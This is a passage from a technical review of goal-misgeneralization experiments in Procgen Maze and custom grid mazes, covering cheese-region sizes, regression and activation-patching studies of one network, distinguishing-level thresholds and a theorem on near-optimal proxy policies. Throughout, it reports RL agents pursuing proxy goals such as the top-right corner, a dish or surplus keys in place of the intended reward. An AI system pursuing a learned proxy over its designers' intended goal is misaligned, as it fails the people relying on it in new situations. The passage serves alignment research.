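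Even a small region moves the cheese in most training levels. A 2×2 region without walls has three squares off the corner, so the cheese is away from the corner in about 75% of levels. In an open 5×5 region, 24 of the 25 squares are off the corner, which makes 96%. Walls change these figures slightly. If only 13 of the 25 squares were open, including the corner, the share would be 92%. (These percentages and the other calculations below come from the geometry of the grid and the published settings. Langosco and colleagues do not give them.)

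In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In Maze, when the cheese was placed within a 2×2 region, it was off the corner in perhaps three-quarters of training levels. Yet Mini and colleagues found that the agent trained on those levels, like the one trained with the cheese always in the corner, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares.

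The difference is how far the cheese moved. A mouse that went to the corner and then searched nearby would still get the cheese every time, but a little later.

The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one direct route between any two squares. The routes to the corner and the cheese are the same up to a fork. A mouse that visits the corner first walks from the fork to the corner and back before continuing to the cheese, so the detour is twice the distance from the fork to the corner.

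If the corridors run fairly directly, the farthest square of a 5×5 region is 8 steps from the corner, four across and four down, so the longest detour is 16 steps. At the discount factor of 0.999, that detour reduces the return by 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. The average square is only 4 steps from the corner, so a typical detour would reduce the return by at most about 0.8%. Winding corridors can make the walk longer, but a 32-step detour would reduce the return by only 3.2%.

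The time limit adds little pressure to reach the cheese quickly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) reran a different Maze experiment from the same group with the original code, and reported a limit of 500 steps in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. A mouse that takes 80 steps to reach the cheese instead of 64 is still well within that limit.

### A corner-seeking rule that costs nothing

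The detour gives an upper limit on how much the corner habit hurts performance, but these agents could hardly have carried it out as described because they have no memory. On its way back from the corner, the mouse recrosses squares and sees essentially the same picture as before, so the network gives the same action probabilities. If the mouse was likely to move towards the corner the first time, it is likely to do so again.

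A network without memory can more easily learn to head for the corner while the mouse is far away and switch to the cheese once it is close. If the fork lies inside the region and the mouse switches before reaching it, this rule produces the shortest path to the cheese. It therefore gives the same reward in training as going for the cheese from the start, even though the cheese is almost never in the corner itself.

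How often the fork lies inside the region therefore matters. Peli, who worked on the statistics for the study of these networks, writes that with a 5×5 region the fork is inside in almost all cases that can arise in training, though the team had not formally searched the training set for exceptions. If the claim is right, a level can meet the strict definition of distinguishing and still give the mouse no reason to leave the route to the corner until the last few steps.

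In the largest mazes, which are 25×25, the mouse needs at least 48 steps to get from the bottom left corner to the top right. If the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at most 8 steps from the corner, they share at least the first 40 steps. With a 15×15 region, they can separate 28 steps from the corner, before the mouse is halfway there. Larger regions give the mouse practice at leaving the route to the corner earlier.

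The rule fails in test mazes where the mouse has to turn off near the start. A similar rule in CoinRun, to run right and turn aside for any nearby coin, would do much better because the main route through a level passes near most of the places where a coin can be. In a maze, the route to the corner may never come near the cheese. The agent trained on the 5×5 region goes to distant cheese in some test mazes and towards the corner in others.

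### A 5×5 region in a small maze and a large one

The region has a fixed size in squares, but the mazes vary from 3×3 to 25×25. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report the same range from their rerun. A 5×5 region fills a 5×5 maze but covers only 4% of a 25×25 one. A 15×15 region fills every maze up to that size and covers 36% of the largest.

If a maze fits inside the region, its cheese can be on any free square, as in the test. An agent trained with cheese "in the corner" therefore also gets some fully randomized levels, and it gets more of them as the region grows. Suppose a maze's side is equally likely to be any odd number from 3 to 25. Two of the twelve sizes fit inside a 5×5 region and seven fit inside a 15×15 region, so 58% of the 15×15 agent's training levels would have no restriction on the cheese.

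The table shows how several quantities change with the region's side length. The last column gives the share of fully randomized test levels in which the cheese falls inside the training region, under the same assumption about maze sizes. All the figures ignore the effect of walls.

| Side of region | Squares off the corner | Cost of the longest detour | Share of a 25×25 maze | Test levels with cheese inside the region |
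|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7% |
| 5 | 96% | 1.6% | 4% | 30% |
| 10 | 99% | 3.5% | 16% | 59% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 5.4% | 36% | 81% |

Nearly all the squares in a 5×5 region are already off the corner, but the region still covers little of a large maze. Langosco and colleagues found that performance kept improving as the region grew, so how much of the maze the region covers looks like a better guide to the results than the share of levels with moved cheese.

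The last column also shows that this improvement may only reflect more of the test resembling the training. If agents learned to get cheese inside their training region and ignore it everywhere else, their success from cheese inside the region alone would rise from 7% of test levels at 2×2 to 81% at 15×15. Showing that agents extrapolate further as the region grows would require scoring them on cheese outside it.

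Some of the remaining test levels are also easy, because the cheese lies on the way to the corner. Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 random mazes and discarded those without a fork and those with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, which left 5,239. In nearly half of the random mazes, a mouse that went to the corner and took any cheese on the way or close by would usually succeed. A mouse with no interest in distant cheese could therefore score about 5 out of 10 on fully randomized mazes.

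Small mazes probably lower the region size at which agents appear to pursue the cheese, because they provide randomized training levels and make the test easier. If every maze were 25×25, a 15×15 region would leave 64% of the squares without cheese throughout training, and agents might need a larger region to do equally well. What agents learn from small mazes may also be limited. A route through a 5×5 maze takes at most 16 steps, so an agent could learn to go for any cheese that close without learning to cross a large maze for it.

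Shah and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with coins in the last fifth of the level, so the coin region grew with the level's size. In a 25×25 maze, a 5×5 region also spans a fifth of each side, but it covers only a twenty-fifth of the area.

### Location still mattered at 15×15

Mini and colleagues provide some evidence on the larger regions. For each network from 3×3 to 15×15, they fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, to the results from about 550 mazes. It predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese from three distances:

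- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square

The third distance, from the cheese to the top-right square, bears on the corner habit. In all 13 networks, the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese the farther the cheese was from that square, with the other two distances held constant. The coefficient was −1.94 for the 3×3 network and −1.73 for the 15×15 one. Across the networks it ranged from −1.21 to −2.29, without steadily shrinking as the region grew. Mini and colleagues warn against reading much into the size of such coefficients and put more trust in their signs, which here are all negative.

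This supports the claim that agents rely on location until the region is quite large, and it suggests that they still relied on it somewhat at 15×15. It does not show how often they missed the cheese by then, because the coefficient describes where failures happen and can be just as large for an agent that fails in 5% of mazes as for one that fails in 30%. The persistent effect of distance is therefore compatible with the improvement that Langosco and colleagues report.

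Maze size complicates this result as well. In a 15×15 maze, no square is more than about 20 squares from the top-right corner in a straight line, so cheese farther away occurs only in larger mazes. Those mazes also tend to have longer routes with more chances to take a wrong turn. The regression controls for the distance from the fork to the cheese but not from the start to the fork, and it counts every miss the same, wherever the mouse ends up. Some of the networks' apparent preference for the corner could therefore be ordinary difficulty with large mazes. Testing all the networks only in 25×25 mazes, and recording whether the mouse ended up in the corner or got stuck elsewhere, would help distinguish a preference for the corner from difficulty with large mazes.

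## What the agent trained on a 5×5 cheese region does in new mazes

Researchers have studied one network from the maze sweep far more closely than the others. It is the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese placed somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. The agent gets the cheese in nearly every training maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent still reaches it in most mazes but heads for the top-right corner in many others, so it has learned something between the proxy goal and the intended one. Mini and colleagues picked this network because it showed goal misgeneralization and was large enough to be hard to understand. It has 3.5 million trained weights and 15 convolutional layers, which look for local patterns in an image.

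### How often it reaches the cheese

Of the 10,000 random mazes, 5,239 remained after screening, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of those. An earlier analysis by the same team, quoted in the discussion under Peli's statistical follow-up, gave 69.1% on a different sample. The gap of about two points matters little here.

The accounts of the screening also differ. Mini and colleagues write that they removed mazes with the cheese in the training region as well as mazes without a fork. Peli mentions removing only the mazes without a fork, but reports the same 5,239 mazes. If some mazes with cheese in the training region stayed in the sample, the agent's success rate with cheese outside that region would be below 71.4%, because it almost always reaches cheese inside it.

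The agent missed the cheese in about 1,500 mazes, but it did not always go to the corner instead. In some mazes it reached neither, and in others it followed the route towards the corner and stopped short.

### Which mazes it gets right

The team tested 11 measurements of each maze to see which predicted success. Ten were distances between landmarks (the cheese, the fork, the top-right square and the top-right 5×5 region), measured both in a straight line and in steps along the corridors. The eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the game grid.

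They fitted a separate logistic regression to each measurement, using 80% of the mazes, and checked its predictions on the other 20%. Always predicting success would be right 71.4% of the time. Six measurements did better:

| Measurement used alone | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right region, straight line | 77.5% |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% |
| Fork to cheese, straight line | 76.1% |
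| Fork to cheese, steps | 75.4% |
| Cheese to top-right region, steps | 73.5% |
| Cheese to top-right square, steps | 73.2% |

The other five scored between 70.8% and 71.3%. Four of them were distances from the fork, where the routes separated, to the top-right square or region, so knowing only that distance did not help.

Many of these measurements overlap. Cheese that is far from the fork in a straight line is usually also many steps away, for example, and the correlation between the two distances is 0.89. A regression on all six measurements was right 84.1% of the time, but overlap of this kind can make individual coefficients misleading. The team therefore kept the three measurements whose coefficients never changed sign over 2,000 random splits of the data. Those three gave 82.4%:

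| Measurement | Coefficient | Correct predictions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Fork to cheese, steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Fork to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. Judging by the size of the coefficients, the team probably measured each distance in standard deviations, a typical amount of variation between mazes. If so, cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner has about a quarter of the odds of success (e^−1.405 ≈ 0.25), with the other two distances held constant. In one maze, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese on the right-hand side, but in another it ignores cheese only two squares from its starting point in the bottom left.

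A regression cannot show what causes the mouse to turn which way. There is better evidence for the effect of the number of steps, because the researchers also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the corridor from the fork to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse reliably became less likely to take its first step towards the cheese. They looked at the first step because the mouse picks each action at random, weighted by probability, so it has more chances to go wrong in a long corridor even if it sets off in the right direction.

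The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is weaker. An agent that weighed a discounted reward at the cheese against one at the corner would respond only to the number of steps, so Mini and colleagues interpret an additional effect of straight-line distance as a sign that visual closeness to the cheese triggers pursuit of it. But when Peli repeated the regression on a second batch of 10,000 attempts, leaving out this distance did not reduce accuracy. Across the 13 networks trained on regions from 3×3 to 15×15, the coefficient for steps is always negative, but the one for straight-line distance from the fork is zero in three networks and positive in one.

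### Channels that follow the cheese

One layer about halfway through the network produces 128 channels. Each is a 16×16 grid of numbers, called activations, that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels that tracked its position.

To test whether the network uses these 11 channels, the researchers ran it on one maze with the channels' activations replaced by those from another maze. If the channels matter only because they record where the cheese is, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was not. The channels therefore influence the choice mainly through the cheese's position, though the 11% suggests they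 carry some other information too.

A second measure gave a less clear result. Across every open square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the action probabilities by an average of 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with it in a random place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the averages were 0.60% and 0.54%. The averages may be small partly because, at many squares, the same next step leads towards both the cheese and the corner.

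The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing one of 32,768 activations. When they set one point in channel 55 to +5.5, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well the farther the target was from the route to the top-right corner. When they swapped in activations from mazes with the cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. A false cheese signal thus tends to fail in the same places where real cheese fails to attract the mouse.

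The researchers measured how well the edits controlled the mouse by taking the direct path to each square and calculating the geometric mean of the probabilities of its steps. In 13×13 mazes with no cheese, the average was 0.647 after an edit to channel 55 and 0.695 after an edit to all 11 channels. These figures are per step, so they overstate how often the mouse would reach the square. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1% of the time. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, which suggests that the network also uses the cheese's position in ways the researchers had not found.

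In another experiment, the researchers removed most of the cheese's influence. They recorded the layer's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference at every step. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the difference did not produce a comparable increase. The subtraction often made the mouse behave as if the maze had no cheese. It worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, so it probably hides cheese at that position.

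The researchers made a similar adjustment for the corner by comparing each maze with an edited copy in which the mouse could reach a higher point in the top right. Adding this difference made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Adding the corner difference and subtracting the cheese difference at the same time produced both effects.

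### Direction signals that point to the corner

A later project examined the same network's last convolutional layer, just before the part that chooses an action. Some channels in that layer act as direction signals. High activation in channel 121 goes with moving up, and high activation in channel 73 goes with moving right. In mazes like those in training, when the mouse was at a fork and channel 73 was highly active, the cheese was to the right 98% of the time. When the cheese was outside the training region, it was to the right at such forks only 33% of the time, and the corner was to the right in the other cases. The mouse still went right in 98% of those mazes.

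The project then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of size 15×15 with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The agent's success rate rose from 40% to 52%, so the upward signal had been causing some of the failures. But going up is seldom useful in these mazes. In training mazes, the same signal helps the agent reach the cheese, so removing it is not a general fix.

Halfway through the network, some channels still track cheese that is far from the corner, but by the last convolutional layer the direction signals often point to the corner instead. This suggests that the failure arises between these layers, but how it arises is still unexplained.

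### Several goals or one rule

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. Their measurements show that the cheese's position influences the mouse's choice and that distances partly predict the outcome. But the regression is a single smooth formula, so it could be just as accurate if the mouse followed one rule, under which the cheese matters less the farther away it is. The 11 channels might also record where the cheese is without representing a goal of reaching it.

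Peli leans towards describing the network as a set of simple decision rules, called shards, whose influence depends on the situation. In training, when the mouse clearly moved towards the cheese, the cheese was nearly always close to both the mouse and the corner. On this account, cheese being close to the mouse and cheese being close to the corner each make the mouse more likely to go for it in a new maze.

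Peli also suggests a rival explanation in which the agent's values stay fixed. Suppose the agent gets some value on every turn for being near the corner, gets more for being on the cheese's square, discounts later rewards, and has not learned that taking the cheese ends the episode. It would then favour cheese near the corner without switching goals. Peli doubts that such a model would predict the details but thinks it deserves a fair test. Statistics on choices at the fork cannot show whether this explanation is right, because they cover only one decision per maze.

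A commenter on Peli's follow-up raised a different objection, that the network was too weak to support conclusions about smarter agents. The commenter suggested that an agent with a larger network, a different design and enough training might learn to search explicitly for the cheese. One of the researchers replied that the network is easily strong enough for its training task, since a version with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to get the cheese every time. Retrained networks of the same design also behaved similarly. Another reader thought the simplicity of the task mattered more than the size of the network.

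The reply is convincing about capacity, but it doesn't show what an agent with a different design would learn. The commenter offered an even bet that DreamerV3, an algorithm that also learns a model of its environment, would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. That result would have somewhat surprised the researcher. Neither reported running the experiment. A more capable agent would still have the same problem in training, because it loses almost no reward by following the route to the corner until the cheese is close.

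### Agents trained on other regions

The researchers examined the other networks only briefly. In the comments on Peli's follow-up, one of them reports that nearby cheese attracted agents trained on a range of region sizes, and that subtracting the cheese difference had broadly the same effect on them. The evidence that even the 15×15 agent sometimes went to the corner is a few videos in which it missed the cheese and, as the researcher recalled without being sure, went up and right.

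The commenter predicted that the 15×15 agent would get the cheese in more than 95% of test mazes. The researcher called this a nice prediction and pointed to the graph by Langosco and colleagues, so the graph probably supports it, but nobody in the thread states a measured rate.

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) also reports that agents become less biased towards the corner as the region grows, and that its agents always learned a location rather than a feature of the goal, whatever the training method. That claim would be too strong for the 5×5 agent, because it reaches cheese outside its training region in most mazes.

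The commenter also predicted that the agent would nearly always find the cheese if the 25 possible cheese positions in training were scattered over the whole maze instead of confined to the corner. The researcher thought there was a good chance of something close to that. If they are right, the spread of the positions matters more than their number. Nobody in the thread reports testing this.

### One agent with several success rates

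The 5×5 agent's success rate depends heavily on the choice of test mazes. Screening removed 4,761 of the 10,000 random mazes, and most of those removed were probably easy. If the agent got the cheese in all 4,761, its success rate across all 10,000 would be about 85%.

| Test mazes | Share in which the agent gets the cheese |
|---|---|
| Cheese in the training region | Nearly 100% |
| All random mazes | Up to about 85% |
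| Random mazes left after screening | 71.4% |
| 15×15 mazes, cheese in the bottom right corner | 40% |
| 25×25 mazes, cheese in the bottom right corner | Very low (no exact figure) |

Suppose a researcher defines the threshold as the smallest region that produces an agent with an 80% success rate. A 5×5 region might be enough if the agent is tested on all random mazes, but it would not be enough if the agent is tested only on the mazes left after screening.

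Even with a fixed set of test mazes, agents with the same average success rate can behave differently. Two agents might each miss the cheese in 15% of mazes, one because it sometimes takes a wrong turn, wherever the cheese is, and the other because it heads for the corner whenever the cheese is far from there. If most of the cheese later turned up in the bottom right, the first agent would do about as well as before, while the second would usually fail. Researchers need success rates for each cheese position to tell the two agents apart.

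## Grid mazes with one distinguishing level in 100,000 to one in 10

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three maze games of their own to test shares of distinguishing levels far below CoinRun's 2%, starting at one in 100,000. In two of the games, agents kept pursuing the proxy goal until about 10% of their training levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough to stop them from pursuing it.

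These figures are for domain randomization, the standard way to train on generated levels, in which a program draws every level from a fixed distribution. The group also tried methods that favour levels where the agent does badly, and most agents trained this way needed fewer distinguishing levels.

### Mixing two kinds of level

For each game, the researchers wrote two level generators, one that makes non-distinguishing levels and one that makes mostly distinguishing levels. Each training level comes from the second generator with probability α and from the first otherwise. They tested nine values of α from 0.001% to 10%, each roughly triple the last, plus baselines at 0% and 100%. At 0%, agents train on no levels from the second generator, as in the original demonstrations of the failure. The 100% baseline gives an idea of the best score to expect, because every test level also comes from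 the second generator.

The agents were trained with PPO. They played 256 copies of the game in parallel for 128 steps, after which the network was updated and new levels were drawn. If every copy got a new level after each update, an agent went through about 1.56 million levels in 200 million steps, whereas the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues replayed the same 100,000. The table shows how many distinguishing levels some of the shares amount to under that assumption.

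| α | Distinguishing levels per batch of 256 | Distinguishing levels in 200 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.003 | 16 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 156 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 1,560 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 15,600 |
| 3% | 7.7 | 46,900 |
| 10% | 26 | 156,000 |

When 0.1% of levels distinguish the two goals, about three-quarters of the batches contain none of these levels, so most updates to the network reward the two goals equally. At 10%, practically every batch contains some.

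A sweep this wide was practical because the games are small and fast. One training run took about 40 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, or an hour for the longest game. All the domain-randomization runs together would have taken about 136 hours. That is less time than five CoinRun runs, each of which took 30 hours on an older processor, as reported by Langosco and colleagues.

### Three games

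All three games take place on a 13×13 grid where each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The mouse starts on a random open square, can move in four directions, and has at most 128 steps. The grids are more like open rooms with scattered blocks, and there are usually several routes between two squares, while Procgen mazes have one direct route. Because the grids are all the same size, no agent gets extra practice from tiny mazes where the cheese can be anywhere.

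The agent receives a stack of yes-or-no grids, called channels, that mark the walls, the mouse and the objects. It always sees the whole maze. The network uses the same memoryless design as Langosco and colleagues, and the discount factor is again 0.999.

**Cheese in the Corner** is a simplified version of the Maze experiment. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The proxy goal is to reach the top left corner, where the cheese is in non-distinguishing levels. In levels from the second generator, the cheese can be on any open square except the mouse's starting square.

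In **Cheese on a Dish**, the proxy goal is to reach a dish instead of the corner. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. In non-distinguishing levels, the cheese and the dish share a random square. In distinguishing levels, they are on different squares. Reaching either one ends the episode, so a mouse that reaches the dish first cannot go back for the cheese.

This game derives from another Maze variant by Langosco and colleagues. Their agent trained with a yellow diamond and then had to choose between a red diamond and a yellow line. They intended it to follow the shape, but it tended to choose the line. In the grid version, six channels mark the dish and only one marks the cheese, a deliberate bias towards the proxy that affects the threshold.

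**Keys and Chests** takes more steps to solve. The mouse picks up keys by walking over them and uses up one key for each chest it opens. The only reward is 1 for each chest opened. Langosco and colleagues built the first version by modifying Heist, another Procgen game, following an idea Matthew Barnett published in 2019.

A non-distinguishing level has 3 keys and 10 chests, and a distinguishing level has 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse can open at most 3 chests in either kind, and the episode ends when it has opened 3. Picking up every key is close to the best strategy when there are only 3 keys, but when there are 10, 7 of them are useless. A mouse with the proxy goal collects keys for their own sake as well as chests, so it makes long detours for keys it cannot use.

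| | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Reach the cheese | Reach the cheese | Open chests |
| Proxy goal | Reach the top left corner | Reach the dish | Collect keys as well as chests |
| Non-distinguishing level | Cheese in the corner | Cheese and dish on the same square | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| Distinguishing level | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese and dish apart | 10 keys, 3 chests |
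| Training steps | 200 million | 200 million | 400 million |
| Agents per setting | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Approximate threshold | 10% | 1% | 10% |

### How precise the thresholds are

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each agent in 256 levels from the second generator, for 512 steps per level, which is enough time for at least four attempts at each level. The score is the average return per episode. In the two cheese games, it is close to the share of attempts in which the mouse gets the cheese, because a reward collected after 20 steps keeps 98% of its value.

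In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of test levels, so even a perfect agent would score only about 0.92. An agent that always headed for the corner would score about 0.1, because it starts 12 steps from the corner on average and the cheese could be on any of about 126 other open squares. Both scores are estimates from the published rules of the game. The accidental score in CoinRun was 59%, so a change of goal should be much easier to see in the maze scores.

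The researchers write that misgeneralization in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests lasted until "around" 10%. They do not define the threshold as a particular score. The next value below 10% is 3%, so if agents still failed clearly at 3%, the change could come anywhere between the two. Similarly, the threshold of "about 1%" in Cheese on a Dish could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1%, so it is lower than the other two by a factor of between 3 and 30.

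The number of agents also limits the precision. The graphs show the average over the agents at each setting, with a band of one standard error, which estimates how far chance might have moved the average. With only three agents, as in Cheese on a Dish, this band would contain the true average less than 60% of the time, even if the scores were normally distributed. The choice of test levels matters less, because with 256 of them it should shift an agent's score by about 0.03 at most.

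The graphs average scores across agents, so they cannot confirm a sudden switch, which the group's description of "a threshold below which" performance falls might suggest. Suppose eight agents trained at the same α average 0.5. Each might get the cheese about half the time, or four might nearly always get it and four hardly ever. In the first case, a higher α would gradually improve every agent. In the second, each agent would switch abruptly, and a higher α would make the switch more likely. Scores for the individual agents would distinguish these cases.

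The researchers also tried limiting where the displaced cheese could go, as Langosco and colleagues had done in Maze. They mixed in levels with the cheese in a square region at the corner, and varied the region's side from 1 to 13. Domain randomization produced low scores at every size. The largest region is the whole maze, so these levels were evidently too rare for domain randomization to work even when the cheese could be anywhere. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how large a region would be enough if the cheese moved in most levels.

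### Whether the mouse plays badly or wants the wrong thing

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made two further measurements to check that the low scores in distinguishing levels were not capability failures. They first tested the agents in 256 non-distinguishing levels. In both cheese games, agents trained at every value of α scored highly, so an agent that misses displaced cheese has still learned to find its way around walls. These scores are not directly comparable with those in distinguishing levels, because walls cut off a corner more easily than an interior square. About 18% of the non-distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner are impossible, so a perfect agent would score about 0.81 there.

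They then rescored the agents' behaviour in distinguishing levels as if the reward had been for the proxy goal. The mouse got 1 for its first visit to the corner in one game and 1 for taking the dish in another. This proxy return was high where the true return was low and fell as the true return rose, whereas an agent that had got lost would have scored badly on both.

The result is especially clear in Cheese on a Dish, where the episode ends when the mouse reaches either object. If the mouse often reaches the dish when the cheese is elsewhere, it is navigating well but to the wrong object.

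In Cheese in the Corner, a proxy return well below 1 can still mean that the mouse usually goes to the corner when it can. According to the published description, the second generator can put a wall on the corner square itself, and should do so in about a quarter of levels. Other walls sometimes cut off an open corner. If they do so as often as in the non-distinguishing levels, the mouse can reach the corner in only about 60% of the test levels, and a proxy return of 0.6 would be close to the maximum. In the remaining levels, the proxy return is the same whether the mouse is trying to reach the corner or is lost.

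The evidence from Keys and Chests is weaker. The researchers found it hard to define a proxy return for this game, so they measured the average number of keys the mouse carried. Levels of the second kind have at most three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys has collected more than it can use. The average followed the expected pattern, but it does not show why the mouse kept collecting keys.

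Goals are harder to separate from skill in this game because some of the skill an agent learns in one kind of level does not carry over to the other. An agent trained at 0% never saw a level with more than three keys, so carrying a fourth makes its inventory look different from anything in training, and it might play badly for that reason. Agents trained at 100% also did worse in levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, which they had never encountered.

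Collecting too many keys also lowers the return only slightly. If a mouse spent 50 extra steps on keys and then opened three chests, its return would fall by about 5%. A large drop would have to come from chests that the mouse never opens, perhaps because it runs out of time or keeps wandering after it has the keys. Either a wrong goal or confusion could cause this.

### One maze with the cheese in 122 places

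For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers also mapped how well an agent performed with the cheese in different positions. They made 122 copies of one maze, all with the same starting square but each with the cheese on a different open square. They ran an agent for 512 steps in each copy and coloured the cheese's square on a map according to the agent's average return. They made one map for each value of α.

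Unlike an average success rate, such a map shows where an agent fails. As α rose, the agents succeeded with cheese in a larger part of the maze, though the researchers call this only a rough progression. This suggests stages between ignoring the cheese and pursuing it everywhere. But an agent can succeed in part of the maze without having partly adopted the intended goal. For example, an agent that heads for the corner but turns aside for nearby cheese would succeed when the cheese is in a band of squares on either side of its route.

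Some of the maps show what the researchers call "blind spots", cheese positions that an agent fails to handle. They conclude that the training methods do not produce perfectly robust agents. An average over random levels could easily hide such failures, since one bad square out of 122 lowers the average return by less than 0.01.

Each map shows the first of the eight agents trained at that setting, in a single maze. A blind spot could therefore be specific to that agent or to the layout of the walls around that square. Maps for different values of α also come from separately trained agents, so part of any difference between neighbouring values may be chance. Maps for all eight agents would show whether they have the same blind spots, and whether agents at the threshold each succeed partially or some succeed while others fail.

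### The stated share and the true one

Abdel Sadek and colleagues count every level from the second generator as distinguishing, but some are not. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse cannot reach the cheese in about 7% of these levels, and the cheese lands in the corner by chance in just under 1%. Stated α values of 10% and 1% are therefore really about 9.2% and 0.92%.

The true share is even smaller if it includes only levels that would penalize a mouse heading for the corner. In roughly another 10% of levels, the cheese is on the mouse's route, so it collects the reward by accident. At a stated α of 10%, such a mouse therefore loses an available reward in about 8.3% of all training levels.

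But impossible levels, where the mouse cannot reach the cheese, are more common among the non-distinguishing levels. At a stated α of 10%, the mouse can reach the cheese in about 83% of all training levels. Levels that penalize a corner-seeking mouse are 8.3% of all training levels, or almost exactly a tenth of the levels where it can reach the cheese. For Cheese in the Corner, the errors in the stated share therefore largely cancel out if one counts only levels that can give a reward. Even the uncorrected error is small compared with the gap between 3% and 10%, two of the values tested.

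In Keys and Chests, the number of keys and chests only roughly determines whether a level is distinguishing. In some levels with 10 keys, all the keys lie on the shortest route through the chests, so an agent loses no time by collecting them. In some levels with 3 keys, an agent that fetches keys too eagerly reaches the chests much later. The first kind of level makes the true α lower than stated, and the second makes it higher. Agents trained at a stated α of 0% may therefore have had a slight incentive not to overvalue keys, but they still collected too many.

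### Ten per cent here and two per cent in CoinRun

The researchers compare their thresholds with the CoinRun experiment, where they write that randomizing the goal in 2% of levels "prevents goal misgeneralization". Langosco and colleagues made a weaker claim, that 2% improved results greatly and higher percentages improved them further. If a great reduction in misgeneralization also counted as success in the mazes, the thresholds there might be lower than 10%. Part of the apparent difference between the games may come from holding the mazes to a stricter standard.

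The number of different examples is unlikely to fully explain why the CoinRun agents improved so much. They had only about 2,000 levels with random coins, which they replayed. Agents in Cheese in the Corner still pursued the proxy goal at α = 1%, although a typical run at that setting included about 15,600 levels from the second generator.

The amount of reward at stake doesn't explain the difference between the two games either. When 1% of training levels are distinguishing levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses a reward in about 0.8% of its training levels. By the earlier estimate, an agent that always runs right in CoinRun also loses a reward in about 0.8% of levels when 2% have randomly placed coins. At these percentages, the CoinRun agents had largely stopped running past the coin, but the mice were still going to the corner.

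## Why a rare level may or may not change what is learned

Training seldom finds the best possible policy, so an agent can keep a wrong goal that lowers its score only slightly. If levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one are rare enough, an agent can pursue the proxy everywhere and still score almost as well as possible in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved this for domain randomization. Their theorem shows how goal misgeneralization can persist even when some training levels penalize it, but it does not explain why 2% distinguishing levels were enough to make a large difference in CoinRun while 1% was too little in Cheese in the Corner.

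### A theorem about nearly optimal policies

Suppose the return in every level lies between 0 and 1. A policy is approximately optimal if its average return over the training levels is within ε, the training slack, of the best possible average. A share α of the training levels and a share β of the test levels are distinguishing, where C is the required shortfall in return. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

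Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π for which all of the following hold, where V is the average return on the intended goal and V* is the best possible average:

- V(π) ≥ V* − ε in the training levels
- π gets the highest possible return on the proxy goal in the test levels
- V(π) < V* − βC in the test levels

For example, if ε is 0.01, α is 0.005, β is 1 and C is 0.9, then some policy loses at most half a percentage point of return in training but more than 90 points in the test.

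The proof builds this policy level by level. In non-distinguishing levels, π follows any policy that is best for the proxy goal. By definition, that policy is also best for the intended goal, so π loses nothing. In distinguishing levels, π follows a proxy-seeking policy that falls more than C short on the intended goal. It can lose at most 1 in such a level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε. In the test, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss there is more than βC.

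The construction assumes that a policy can tell which level it is in and can act differently in each. CoinRun shows the agent only part of a level, so the theorem does not apply to it exactly. A network may also be unable to learn the policy constructed in the proof.

The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. The policy that pursues the intended goal perfectly is also approximately optimal, and the proof does not determine which approximately optimal policy training will find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they describe the possibility of misgeneralization "rather than modeling inductive bias".

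A proxy-seeking policy can still be approximately optimal when α exceeds ε. The proof allows for a loss of 1 in every distinguishing level, but the real loss is often smaller. If the policy loses L on average in those levels, its total loss is αL, and it is approximately optimal whenever αL ≤ ε. For example, if L is 0.41 and α is 2%, the total loss is about 0.008, which is within an ε of 0.01 even though α is twice ε. The theorem therefore doesn't predict a threshold at α = ε or at any other value of α.

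### The same loss with different results

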